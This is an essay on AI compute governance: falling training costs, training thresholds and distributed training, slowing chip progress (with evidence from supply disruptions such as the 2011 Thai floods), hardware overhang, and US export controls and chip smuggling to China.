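Suppose a leading company spends $1 billion on a training run and a smaller one spends $10 million, and both have the same chips and algorithms. With costs falling 4.47-fold a year, the smaller company matches the leader's current model in 3.1 years. By then, the leader's $1 billion buys a model that would cost $100 billion with today's chips and methods. The leader stays ahead by

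head start in years = ln(ratio of budgets) ÷ ln(h × a)

Faster algorithmic progress shortens this head start even if the ratio of budgets stays the same. At tenfold progress, the head start is 1.7 years. Leaders can lengthen it by spending more, and the cost of training leading models has been rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

Secrecy also helps the leaders. OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. Followers can skip the cost of training a model if they steal one or if a developer such as Meta publishes one. They also catch up on tasks where the leaders have little room left to improve. Computers have recognized handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now gives almost no advantage on that task.

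The head start gives a government worried about dangerous capabilities time to prepare. These capabilities will probably appear first at a few large companies, which regulators can monitor, and only later among people nobody is watching. In cybersecurity, the leaders could use their stronger models to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works in every field. A model that is very good at predicting proteins may still not find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly worse model, and even a three-year head start may not be enough.

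A ceiling on training runs would shrink the head start because it stops the leaders from using their larger budgets. Suppose the largest legal run costs $100 million and a smaller company can spend $10 million. At threefold algorithmic progress, the smaller company is about 18 months behind. As hardware gets cheaper, the price of the largest legal run falls, and after 5.8 years the smaller company can afford one and catches up. Freezing hardware progress would prevent that, so slowing it may be more useful alongside a ceiling than on its own. With both, fewer organizations would reach the ceiling, but those that did would still benefit from better algorithms.

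### Running a model takes far fewer chips

Training a model takes about six operations per weight for each token of training text, and running it takes about two per weight for each token it reads or writes. Training a model on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about as much computing as using it to write 30 trillion tokens, or 30 billion answers of a thousand tokens each.

The number of chips needed to run one copy of a model depends mostly on memory, because the model's weights have to fit in it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the leading downloadable models at about one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold such a model, though running it takes some extra memory. By comparison, training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

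Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI. Barnett argues from this gap that a limit should prevent developers from training dangerous models. Deleting a model afterward wouldn't reassure other countries, because developers save many copies during training and spread them over many chips, and nobody can reliably prove that every copy is gone.

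Running a model at a fixed level of ability is also getting cheaper. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) finds a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. It attributes about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. But the cost of running the best available model on the same kinds of test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models are larger and write more before answering. A chip shortage would therefore do little to prevent the use of old capabilities, but it could still make the newest ones scarce.

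Reasoning models are a problem for thresholds based on training compute. They work through a question at length before they answer, which makes them better at mathematics and science without making them larger. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first such models gained as much on some tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. A threshold that counts only training compute excludes the compute used to run the model, so a developer could stay just below the threshold and still match a model trained with far more compute.

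That performance takes extra compute with every use, though. A model that writes a hundred times as much per question answers about a hundredth as many questions on the same chips. Someone with 16 chips could get a few very good answers but couldn't do the work of thousands of experts. Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of reasoning may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch. If so, a cap on the number of chips anyone can use would stay effective longer than a threshold on training, but it would also have to cover ordinary commercial use.

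### Training across many sites

A training threshold works only if authorities notice when someone exceeds it. Developers have usually trained large models at one site, because the chips constantly exchange results and connections between sites are much slower than those within one. Researchers at leading companies and in smaller groups are publishing methods that need less communication. If these become good enough, someone could spread a forbidden training run across many clusters, each too small to attract inspectors.

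Splitting a training run across small clusters doesn't reduce the total computing it needs. Work that takes 100,000 chips at one site would take at least 1,000 clusters of 100 chips to finish in the same time. Collecting that many chips would be hard to hide if governments tracked sales, but much easier to hide if many chips had already gone missing. Barnett lists several responses, including inspecting smaller clusters, limiting the memory of clusters that remain exempt, and watching internet traffic for signs of a shared run. All of them would bring more ordinary computer owners under supervision, and a skilled opponent might disguise the traffic.

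Algorithmic progress makes the problem worse by reducing how many clusters a training run needs. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run that takes 1,000 small clusters today would take 37 in three years, and at ten times a year it would take one. Regulators could keep lowering the size at which inspections begin, but Barnett thinks limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

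It will probably be years before a single chip can train a model as capable as Grok 4. With 2025 methods, one H100 would need about 53,000 years. For one chip to do it in a year, training would have to become 53,000 times more efficient, which would take about ten years if efficiency tripled each year and just under five if it grew tenfold each year. It could take much longer if Gundlach and colleagues are right that small training runs gain less from better algorithms than large ones.

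## Could governments slow hardware progress?

Governments could probably slow the growth of computing power, but they would achieve more by limiting how much computing power factories produce than by holding back chip design. No government has seriously tried either, so much of the evidence comes from accidents that interrupted production.

### The argument in "Slowing Moore's Law"

Gwern's *Slowing Moore's Law* is mainly about brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain in software. Estimates of the speed this would need ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ operations per second. An AI written from scratch might need much less computing power if someone found good enough algorithms, so slower hardware would delay emulation more than it would delay that kind of AI. The argument also applies to today's AI systems, which have improved largely because developers trained them with more compute.

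Gwern argues that better computers need better and cheaper chips, and that only a few enormous factories can make them cheaply because of economies of scale. The governments with authority over those factories could slow progress by withdrawing research subsidies, regulating the industry or penalizing it. If all research stopped, Gwern expects that manufacturers would find some remaining savings and then be unable to cut costs further.

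Gwern argues that sixty years of steady hardware progress don't show that it can't be stopped, because nobody had tried to stop it. Governments subsidized chips throughout that time, and no major war reached the countries that made them. Societies have also abandoned useful technologies before, as Ming China did with its great sea expeditions.

Gwern's main precedent is nuclear weapons. By Gwern's count, only eight countries had them 67 years after Hiroshima, though many people had once thought their spread was inevitable, and newcomers' bombs were crude. A country trying to continue Moore's law alone would have a harder task than building a crude bomb, because it would have to keep improving on the world's best chips.

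One commenter on the essay argued that nuclear treaties are a poor political precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that already had bombs keep them, so the strongest countries gained from signing, but a treaty against better chips would hurt every country that signed it. Gwern also doubts that China would join, because its government depends on economic growth and distrusts international agreements. The programmer Anthony Berglas, who had earlier proposed making faster chips illegal, later decided that governments couldn't restrict hardware effectively.

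Another commenter thought that rich customers would pay ten times as much for chips, so a smaller industry could keep improving them. Gwern replied that the most expensive Intel processor at one large retailer cost only about $1,050, which suggested that buyers wouldn't pay much more. That reply is weaker now, since an H100 AI chip cost about $26,000 in 2025.

Gwern considers only whether chip progress could be slowed, not whether slowing it would be good on balance, and warns that slower economic growth leads to deaths. The essay's main evidence is the rise in hard drive prices after floods in Thailand in 2011. The commenter who rejected the nuclear comparison also objected that this was a temporary shortage. Research had continued, the commenter argued, so there was no reason to expect drives in 2013 to cost more than the old trend predicted.

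### What accidents did to supply

In July 1993 an explosion destroyed a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Japan that made more than half the world's supply of a resin used in chip housings. The company had a one-month stockpile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Explosion Destroys Tokyo Semiconductor-Material Factory* (1993). The average price of memory for immediate delivery rose from $39 to $89 per megabyte in four weeks, according to a news report that Gwern quotes. Big companies with long-term contracts paid much less.

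The resin never ran out. The analyst Jim Handy recalled in TweakTown's *Industry analyst still unsure of the significance of Hynix fire* that chipmakers found plenty of substitutes within a week, and Sumitomo later resumed production. The Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted* reported that buyers had driven up memory prices because they expected a shortage. Memory then stayed scarce until the end of 1995, which Gwern takes as a sign that the fire had lasting effects. Handy disagrees, saying that a shortage was already developing and that the fire made it worse sooner but didn't prolong it.

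Power failures have reduced chip supply before. In December 2010, a 0.07-second voltage drop at Toshiba's flash memory plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, ruined chips that were still being made. The plant was running almost normally within three days, but Toshiba expected to ship 20 percent less for two months, as Charette reported at the time. Toshiba had about 35 percent of the market, so the world lost about 7 percent of its supply in those months, or just under 5 percent over the quarter. Contract prices for the most common type of flash memory rose 3 to 11 percent, according to TrendForce's *DRAMeXchange* (2010).

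A 13-minute power cut at the same site in June 2019 did more damage. Western Digital (2019), which shared the factories' output, expected to lose about six billion gigabytes of flash memory, roughly half its normal quarterly supply according to AnandTech's *Western Digital*. The company put its costs at up to $339 million. Nearly all the production lines were working again within weeks.

The prolonged Thai floods of October 2011 hit an area with about a quarter of the world's capacity for making hard drives. Backblaze, an online backup company that bought drives in bulk, describes the effect on its business in *Farming Hard Drives*. The price of its usual three-terabyte drive rose from about $130 in September to $249 in November. Backblaze took external drives out of their cases and asked customers to buy drives in shops on its behalf. Even so, it spent $2.31 million over two years on storage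 that would have cost $1.78 million if prices had followed their old trend.

Industry analysts had predicted a recovery within a year. Backblaze's cost per gigabyte took two years to return to its September 2011 level of 4.4 cents, and by then the old trend would have brought it down to about 2.4 cents. The cost also fell more slowly afterward:

| Period | Fall in Backblaze's cost per gigabyte | Approximate fall per year |
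|---|---|---|
| January 2009 to January 2011 | 45% | 26% |
| January 2015 to January 2017 | 26% | 14% |
| 2017 to November 2022 | 56% | 14% |

The second row comes from Klein (2017), *HDD Cost/GB Calculated on 75,000 Drives*, and the third from Backblaze (2022). By mid-2017 the old trend would have brought the cost below one cent per gigabyte, but Backblaze was paying about three cents. The commenter who expected prices to return to trend by 2013 was wrong. Gwern was also too optimistic, predicting that a dollar would buy 79 gigabytes by August 2014, when it bought 33.

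### Did the floods cause the slowdown?

The floods explain the two expensive years, but probably not the slower progress that followed. Hard drives get cheaper mainly because engineers fit more data onto each square inch of disk. Byrne (2015), in *Prices for Data Storage Equipment and the State of IT Innovation*, reports that this density doubled every year from 1996 to 2003, grew 30 percent a year until 2010, and then grew only about 10 percent a year. Fontana (2012), in an IBM presentation, *Future Storage Landscape*, reports growth of 40 percent a year until 2010 and about 20 percent afterward. Their rates differ, but both put the slowdown before the floods.

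Mergers are another possible cause, since having fewer competitors might have reduced innovation. Seagate and Western Digital both made large acquisitions around the time of the floods, and the number of drive manufacturers fell from five to three. But Bennato, Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Mergers and Innovation*, found that Seagate did better after the mergers on every measure of innovation they used, including research spending, patents and new products. The results for Western Digital were mixed.

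*Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) models the hard disk drive industry as it shrank from a dozen companies to three. It finds that innovation rises with the number of competitors, then levels off. The study doesn't rule out that the remaining companies simply charged more.

A maturing technology therefore best explains most of the long slowdown. If so, a government that interrupted chip production once could expect to delay progress by a year or two without changing how fast chips improve afterward. Buyers also might not feel the full effect. Byrne found that hard drive prices rose 63 percent in 2012, while the price per terabyte of large storage systems, which contain many drives and much else, fell 20 percent.

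A law could slow hardware progress for longer than an accident could. After the floods, manufacturers rebuilt as quickly as they could, but a law could forbid them from doing so. It would have to keep restricting research or output year after year.

### Research, chip density and output

The simplest step would be to stop subsidizing chips. Sastry and colleagues think government support has probably sped up AI by helping chipmakers lower their costs and expand. But the industry depends on that support less than it once did. TSMC plans to spend up to $64 billion in 2026 alone, more than the US CHIPS Act set aside in total.

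Governments could also tax or restrict private research, but the effect would build slowly. Chip density has doubled about every two years only because companies kept spending more on research. If spending stopped growing and each advance kept getting harder at the rate Bloom and colleagues measured, density would still be doubling about every 3.3 years a decade later.

A more direct rule would limit how densely manufacturers may pack transistors. Burns (2024), in *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips*, proposes this to save energy and money rather than to slow AI. Tightly packed transistors trap heat, so data centers need elaborate cooling. Burns wants society to aim for "computational sufficiency", meaning only as much computing as it needs, but doesn't say what the limit should be.

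Inspectors could check a limit on transistor density by examining finished chips from just three leading-edge manufacturers. But the energy argument for the limit is doubtful. By Burns's own account, the amount of computing per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years until 2009 and every 2.29 years since, largely because transistors got denser. A density limit would give up some of those efficiency gains. Designers could also keep improving AI chips under the limit, for example by using simpler number formats or joining more silicon in one package. Burns hopes that a limit would let new companies into the market, but that would make it harder to govern AI through TSMC's dominance.

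Governments could instead limit output with a cap or a tax. A cap fixes how much compute factories make and lets the price rise. With a tax, the government sets the extra cost, but nobody knows in advance how much less customers will buy. If a 10 percent price rise reduces purchases by about 10 percent, doubling the price halves them. If it reduces them by only 5 percent, the price has to quadruple to halve them. A cap therefore limits compute more reliably, though it would give chipmakers a windfall unless the government auctioned the right to produce.

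A tax would also have to keep rising. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI. A tax that halved sales would set them back by nine months, after which they could grow as fast as before.

### How much growth comes from better chips?

The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold. Dividing one by the other shows that each dollar bought about 1.43 times as much computing each year. This is close to the 1.49-fold yearly improvement that Epoch AI measured in the chips themselves. Because these factors multiply, their shares of the growth come from logarithms:

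share from cheaper computing = ln(1.43) ÷ ln(5) = 22 percent

Most of the growth in training compute has come from companies spending more. Improvements in computing per dollar account for 25 percent of the growth if we use the alternative estimate of 1.49-fold a year. If computing per dollar stopped improving and budgets kept growing, training compute would still grow 3.5-fold a year, and a thousandfold increase would take 5.5 years instead of 4.3. If budgets stopped growing and computing per dollar kept improving, the same increase would take about 19 years.

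IAPS takes its 27 percent share for better chips from Epoch AI, which split the growth in training compute for leading models since 2018 into three physical causes. Each year, chips got 1.41 times faster, developers used 1.69 times as many, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. The share from faster chips could rise soon, because Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense and that developers will reach that length around 2027. If the other two trends continued, faster chips would then account for 40 percent of the growth, though total compute would grow more slowly.

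The same arithmetic shows how different limits would affect the world's stock of AI compute. The calculation below starts with new compute growing 2.5-fold a year, assumes that faster chips account for a factor of 1.41 in that growth, and ignores chips that wear out.

| Limit | World stock after five years (today = 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 98 |
| Chips improve half as fast | 51 |
| Chips stop improving | 27 |
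| Factories make the same number of chips each year | 13 |
| Factories make the same total compute each year | 6 |

Capping output does more than even a complete freeze on chip design, and is easier to define. But the cap has to be on total computing power, because manufacturers can get around much of a cap on the number of chips by making each one more powerful. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65 percent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled, because the newer ones were faster.

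### Do memory and power already set the limit?

A cap on AI chip production works only if it is tighter than whatever already limits production, which in 2026 was mostly the supply of memory. If factories could make processors for ten million AI chips but memory makers could supply only seven million, a cap of eight million would change nothing. A cap of six million would reduce output, as would a limit that reduced the memory supply.

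Like high-bandwidth memory, the flash memory that data centers use to store much of their training data is also in short supply. The price of flash more than doubled in the year to May 2026, according to Federal Reserve economists quoted in Axios' *What the rise in flash drives tells us about inflation (and AI)* (2026). The shortage slowed growth but didn't stop it, since the combined computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled during it.

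Power mostly limits where and how quickly companies can install chips. Epoch AI estimates that a data center takes one to two years to build, and a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three. A new leading-edge fab takes four to five years. A ban on new fabs would therefore do little for the first few years, because existing and nearly finished fabs would still produce chips. But once the ban began to reduce supply, lifting it would not restore supply quickly.

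Slower chip design matters more where electricity is scarce than you would expect from the price figures. New manufacturing processes let a data center do more computing with the same power, so freezing them would restrict a site short of electricity even if its owner had plenty of money.

### Would slower compute mean slower AI?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that AI progress would slow in proportion to compute. They measure progress by "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that an AI system completes half the time. Time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

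In their model, ability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms through experiments, which also need compute. Over time this gives

growth in algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth in experimental compute

Here λ measures how much running more experiments speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If experimental and training compute grow together, halving their growth rate also halves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Time horizons then take twice as long to double, about 14 months instead of seven.

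Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family used nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute lengthened the time horizon by a roughly constant factor, though less so for the largest models. This supports the link between compute and ability when methods stay the same. They didn't test whether better methods depend on compute, which must be true for the large effect to hold.

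In OpenAI's own spending forecasts, compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, the model predicts that AI systems that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For systems that succeed 80 percent of the time, the predicted delay is seven years.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that caps on the computing operations developers may use and the hardware they may own probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically on their own. Researchers could respond by making their experiments more efficient or running their hardware for longer.

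In their model, Whitfill and colleagues also assume that AI can't speed up its own development without more chips. If AI systems could do most AI research, and research needed ideas more than experiments, slower hardware would delay progress less.

### Hardware overhang

Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, considers a five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities, which governments then lift completely. Hardware keeps improving during the ban. When the ban ends, developers can suddenly train with far more compute, and AI may advance too quickly for anyone to manage safely. The computing power that makes this jump possible is called a hardware overhang. At recent rates, after five years a dollar would buy about seven times as much computing, and the world would have 98 times as much AI compute.

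*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) warns that cheap hardware could also let small teams build superintelligent AI. It suggests that large, well-funded teams should invest heavily in hardware so that one of them builds it first, but concedes that this could leave less time to make AI safe.

Overhang is mainly an objection to pausing AI training while chip production continues. Slowing hardware would shrink the overhang. If factories made no more compute each year than they do now, the stock after five years would be 6 times today's instead of 98 times. A ban on new models might also reduce demand for chips, although people would still need many chips to run existing models.

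Heninger looked for overhangs in other technologies and found none. A commenter on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replied that AI may be different because it may be limited mainly by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The commenter argued that most technologies advance only as fast as research on them, so if that research pauses, they have nothing to catch up on when it resumes.

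Limits on chips could also create a backlog. Engineers might keep developing processes that factories weren't allowed to use, then introduce several at once when the limits ended. Hard drive progress didn't catch up this way after the Thai floods, but it was already slowing, so this is weak evidence. New fabs take years to build, which would at least spread out any catch-up.

The danger of catching up quickly after a pause depends on where the risk comes from. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that faces one risk for as long as it has a powerful AI model and another each time it moves to a more capable one. A pause keeps the laboratory at its current model for longer, but if compute grows in the meantime, the laboratory then moves through the later stages faster and spends less time exposed at each. In the paper's model, a pause lowers the total risk if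 it starts before month 12.8 and raises it if it starts later.

This result assumes that each step forward is equally risky however fast the laboratory takes it. If rushing makes a step more dangerous by leaving less time to test the new model, the faster progress after a pause could add more risk than the pause removed.

Growing compute also makes a pause harder to maintain. In the main scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it broke a joint pause at the start, but less than six if it broke the pause two years later. The other countries would then have less time to notice and respond. Slower hardware growth would give them more time.

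*Against “argument from overhang risk”* distinguishes the claim that overhang makes a pause harmful from the weaker, more defensible claim that it makes a pause less useful. Suppose a pause lasts five years and AI catches up completely two years later. Systems that would have appeared during those seven years still arrive late, so people have more time to prepare for them. Only systems due after that arrive on the original schedule.

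AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* expects progress after a pause to fall somewhere between fully catching up and resuming at its old rate. It adds that the difference matters to a leading laboratory deciding whether to pause alone. The laboratory loses a month of its lead for every month it waits if progress resumes at the old rate, but keeps some of that lead if it can catch up. The overhang that makes a worldwide pause riskier would therefore reduce how much of its lead a cautious laboratory loses by pausing alone.

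## Have export controls kept AI chips concentrated?

US export controls have helped hold China's share of the world's AI compute to roughly a tenth, but they haven't kept restricted chips out of the country. Smugglers have brought in hundreds of thousands of them, and Chinese companies have rented others in Southeast Asia, which was generally legal until November 2026. The controls are the closest thing to a real test of governing AI through hardware, because they rely on the concentration of chipmaking to limit who gets compute.

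### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to some goods made abroad. It covers a foreign-made item if the item is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose major equipment is a direct product of such technology or software. The rule reaches Nvidia's AI chips because engineers design them with American software and TSMC makes them partly with American tools. A Malaysian company therefore needs the US government's permission to send one of these chips to China, even if the chip was shipped directly from TSMC's fab in Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia and never entered the United States.

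The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants that permission through a license. The license requirement also applies to later sales of the chip, and it depends on who owns the buyer as well as where the buyer is. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a license even if it operates outside China, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

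Washington can enforce the rule against TSMC because TSMC can't run its fabs without American tools and spare parts. Washington has much less leverage over factories inside China, though separate controls limit the equipment they can buy.

### Limits that kept changing

The first broad controls, in October 2022, restricted sales to China of AI chips that were very fast and could exchange data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia responded with versions that had slower connections. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection speed test, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 percent of an H100's peak speed.

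The H20 was an expensive way to buy computing power. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), and those chips had the combined speed of about 220,000 H100s. Chinese buyers therefore paid about $82,000 per H100-equivalent, when an H100 cost $26,000 elsewhere. Smuggled chips could cost 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, but a smuggled H100 was still cheaper than H20s with the same total peak speed. The H20's fast memory made it better at running models than its peak speed suggests, but a company that wanted to train large models had a strong reason to use the black market.

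In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for AI chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers with different access to them. It also covered the weights of some advanced models. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule. In July it let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again, but Beijing then told Chinese companies to stop ordering Nvidia's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*.

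President Trump went further in December 2025 and agreed to sales of the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review of applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well over the limit. The exporter must show that American customers won't have to wait longer for chips, and sales of a product to China can't exceed half its sales for use in the United States. An American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment.

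The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that these terms could allow exports of up to one million chips, enough to increase China's AI compute by about half. But only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026, according to Grunewald's *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026).

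### Renting and smuggling

Chinese companies could legally avoid the limits by renting chips located abroad. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet didn't count as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company from a third country could buy Nvidia chips, install them in Malaysia and rent them to a customer in Beijing.

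Grunewald reports that Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, worth at least $4.6 billion, and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. American officials suspect that Megaspeed also sent some to China. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 chips and couldn't find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having any of Megaspeed's servers.

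Megaspeed denies smuggling. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all the chips, but it hasn't said how many it found there, and as the seller, it isn't neutral. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Two years later, no one has publicly established where all the chips went.

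Other cases look less ambiguous. A company in Bangkok reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers made by the American firm Super Micro. Grunewald points out that the servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. US prosecutors have charged a Super Micro co-founder with smuggling servers to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. But on December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

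Epoch AI estimated the total from both the export side and the import side. On the export side, it added up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It raised that figure to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, and lowered it because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. These adjustments gave an estimate of about 530,000.

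On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each sold in a year. Reporters had found dozens of sellers, some with a few dozen chips and others with thousands. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It then added chips that buyers had smuggled in without a middleman, and estimated a total of about 700,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Combining the two methods gave an estimate of 660,000.

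Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged cases. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were found in Southeast Asia, the total for those cases would fall by about two-fifths. But the count based on sellers is higher and doesn't rely on Megaspeed. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, had earlier projected 452,000.

The newest estimate, from SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), is that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. SemiAnalysis compares the number of chips that leave factories with the number it can find in data centers outside China. It also uses customs records, because when a Taiwanese server goes to China through Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, while China records an import made in Taiwan. China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan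 reports sending to China.

Ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, explain part of that gap. Nanos and colleagues therefore calculated the average value per unit of the shipments linked to Malaysia and Indonesia. It was $350,000 to $450,000, which is what an AI server costs. They found at least $11 billion of such shipments in 2026.

At $400,000 per eight-chip server, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 chips, which would draw about 0.3 gigawatts. The public records for 2026 therefore support only about a fifth of the headline figure of 1.5 gigawatts. The rest depends on earlier years and on private data that SemiAnalysis sells. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts 1.5 gigawatts to as many as 1.5 million chips, at one kilowatt each. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, as in a full Nvidia rack, the total is about 1.1 million. The table converts that to H100-equivalents,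 and its range runs from all the chips being H100s to all of them being Blackwells.

| Estimate of smuggled chips | Period | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged cases only, from Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 282,000 |
| Zakaria | Through 2025 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Nanos and colleagues | Through late 2026 | 1.1 to 2.7 million |

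Estimates of how many chips have leaked past the controls differ a lot, but the alleged cases alone involve almost three times as many H100-equivalents as xAI used to train Grok 4. Leaks of this size would undermine a worldwide cap meant to prevent every dangerous training run, but a policy that only aims to keep China behind can tolerate them as long as American companies buy far more chips.

### The rule of November 2026

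On November 19, 2026, the United States restricted renting AI chips as well. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires sellers to get a license if they know that AI chips will go to an overseas data center that supplies a "significant" amount of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely, so sellers can't avoid the requirement by not asking.

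A significant amount means more than 12 million TPP in total:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 H100s

A set of 760 H100s is worth about $20 million and is equivalent to about four standard racks of Blackwell chips. A company with that many would need about 70 years to repeat Grok 4's training run, but it could run more than 50 copies of a leading downloadable model. A limit of 760 H100s therefore allows ordinary commercial use while ruling out large training runs at any one site.

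A Chinese developer renting just under the limit at each site would need more than 130 sites to match the 100,000 chips behind Grok 4. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also counts data centers together if their owners have networked them to work as one. The law firm adds that the rule covers chips already abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers, and that chips built into foreign-made servers aren't exempt. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a license. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

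The rule also requires a license to ship AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new license requirements.

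The rest of the rule concerns factories such as TSMC's, where a Chinese firm might get an AI chip it designed made by ordering through another company. Since January 2025, foundries and packaging companies have had to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The new rule removes some of the ways to overcome that presumption when the designer or its parent company is in a country to which exports of these chips need a license.

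Suppliers reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. But they note that a Chinese company can still legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad. They believe more of the restricted chips in China come through the United States than through any other country.

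### How much compute does China have?

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025 and 3 percent of the world's, which implies that China held about 9 percent of the world total. Legal imports and domestic chips alone would have given it about 6 percent. If smuggling was at the top of Epoch AI's range, China's share was about 13 percent. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together supply almost half of the AI compute Chinese companies use, which would put those companies' share of the world total at a little over 10 percent.

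The controls don't account for the whole gap, since American companies also spend far more on data centers. IFP tried to isolate the effect of chip sales by comparing policies for 2026. It estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new AI compute as China that year if China got no American AI chips, whether exported or smuggled. If Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a proposed cut-down Blackwell chip, the advantage would shrink to less than four times. The first figure overstates what the controls achieve in practice, because many chips were smuggled, but the comparison suggests that export policy could change China's supply severalfold.

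People in China's AI industry describe the controls as a real constraint. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published in November in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quoted analysts who also described limits. Ma Jihua said that companies that had planned to run models on H200 chips would have to revise their plans because shipments had stopped. Xiang Ligang pointed to the high cost of building large training clusters and thought the gap with the best American models could last "for quite some time".

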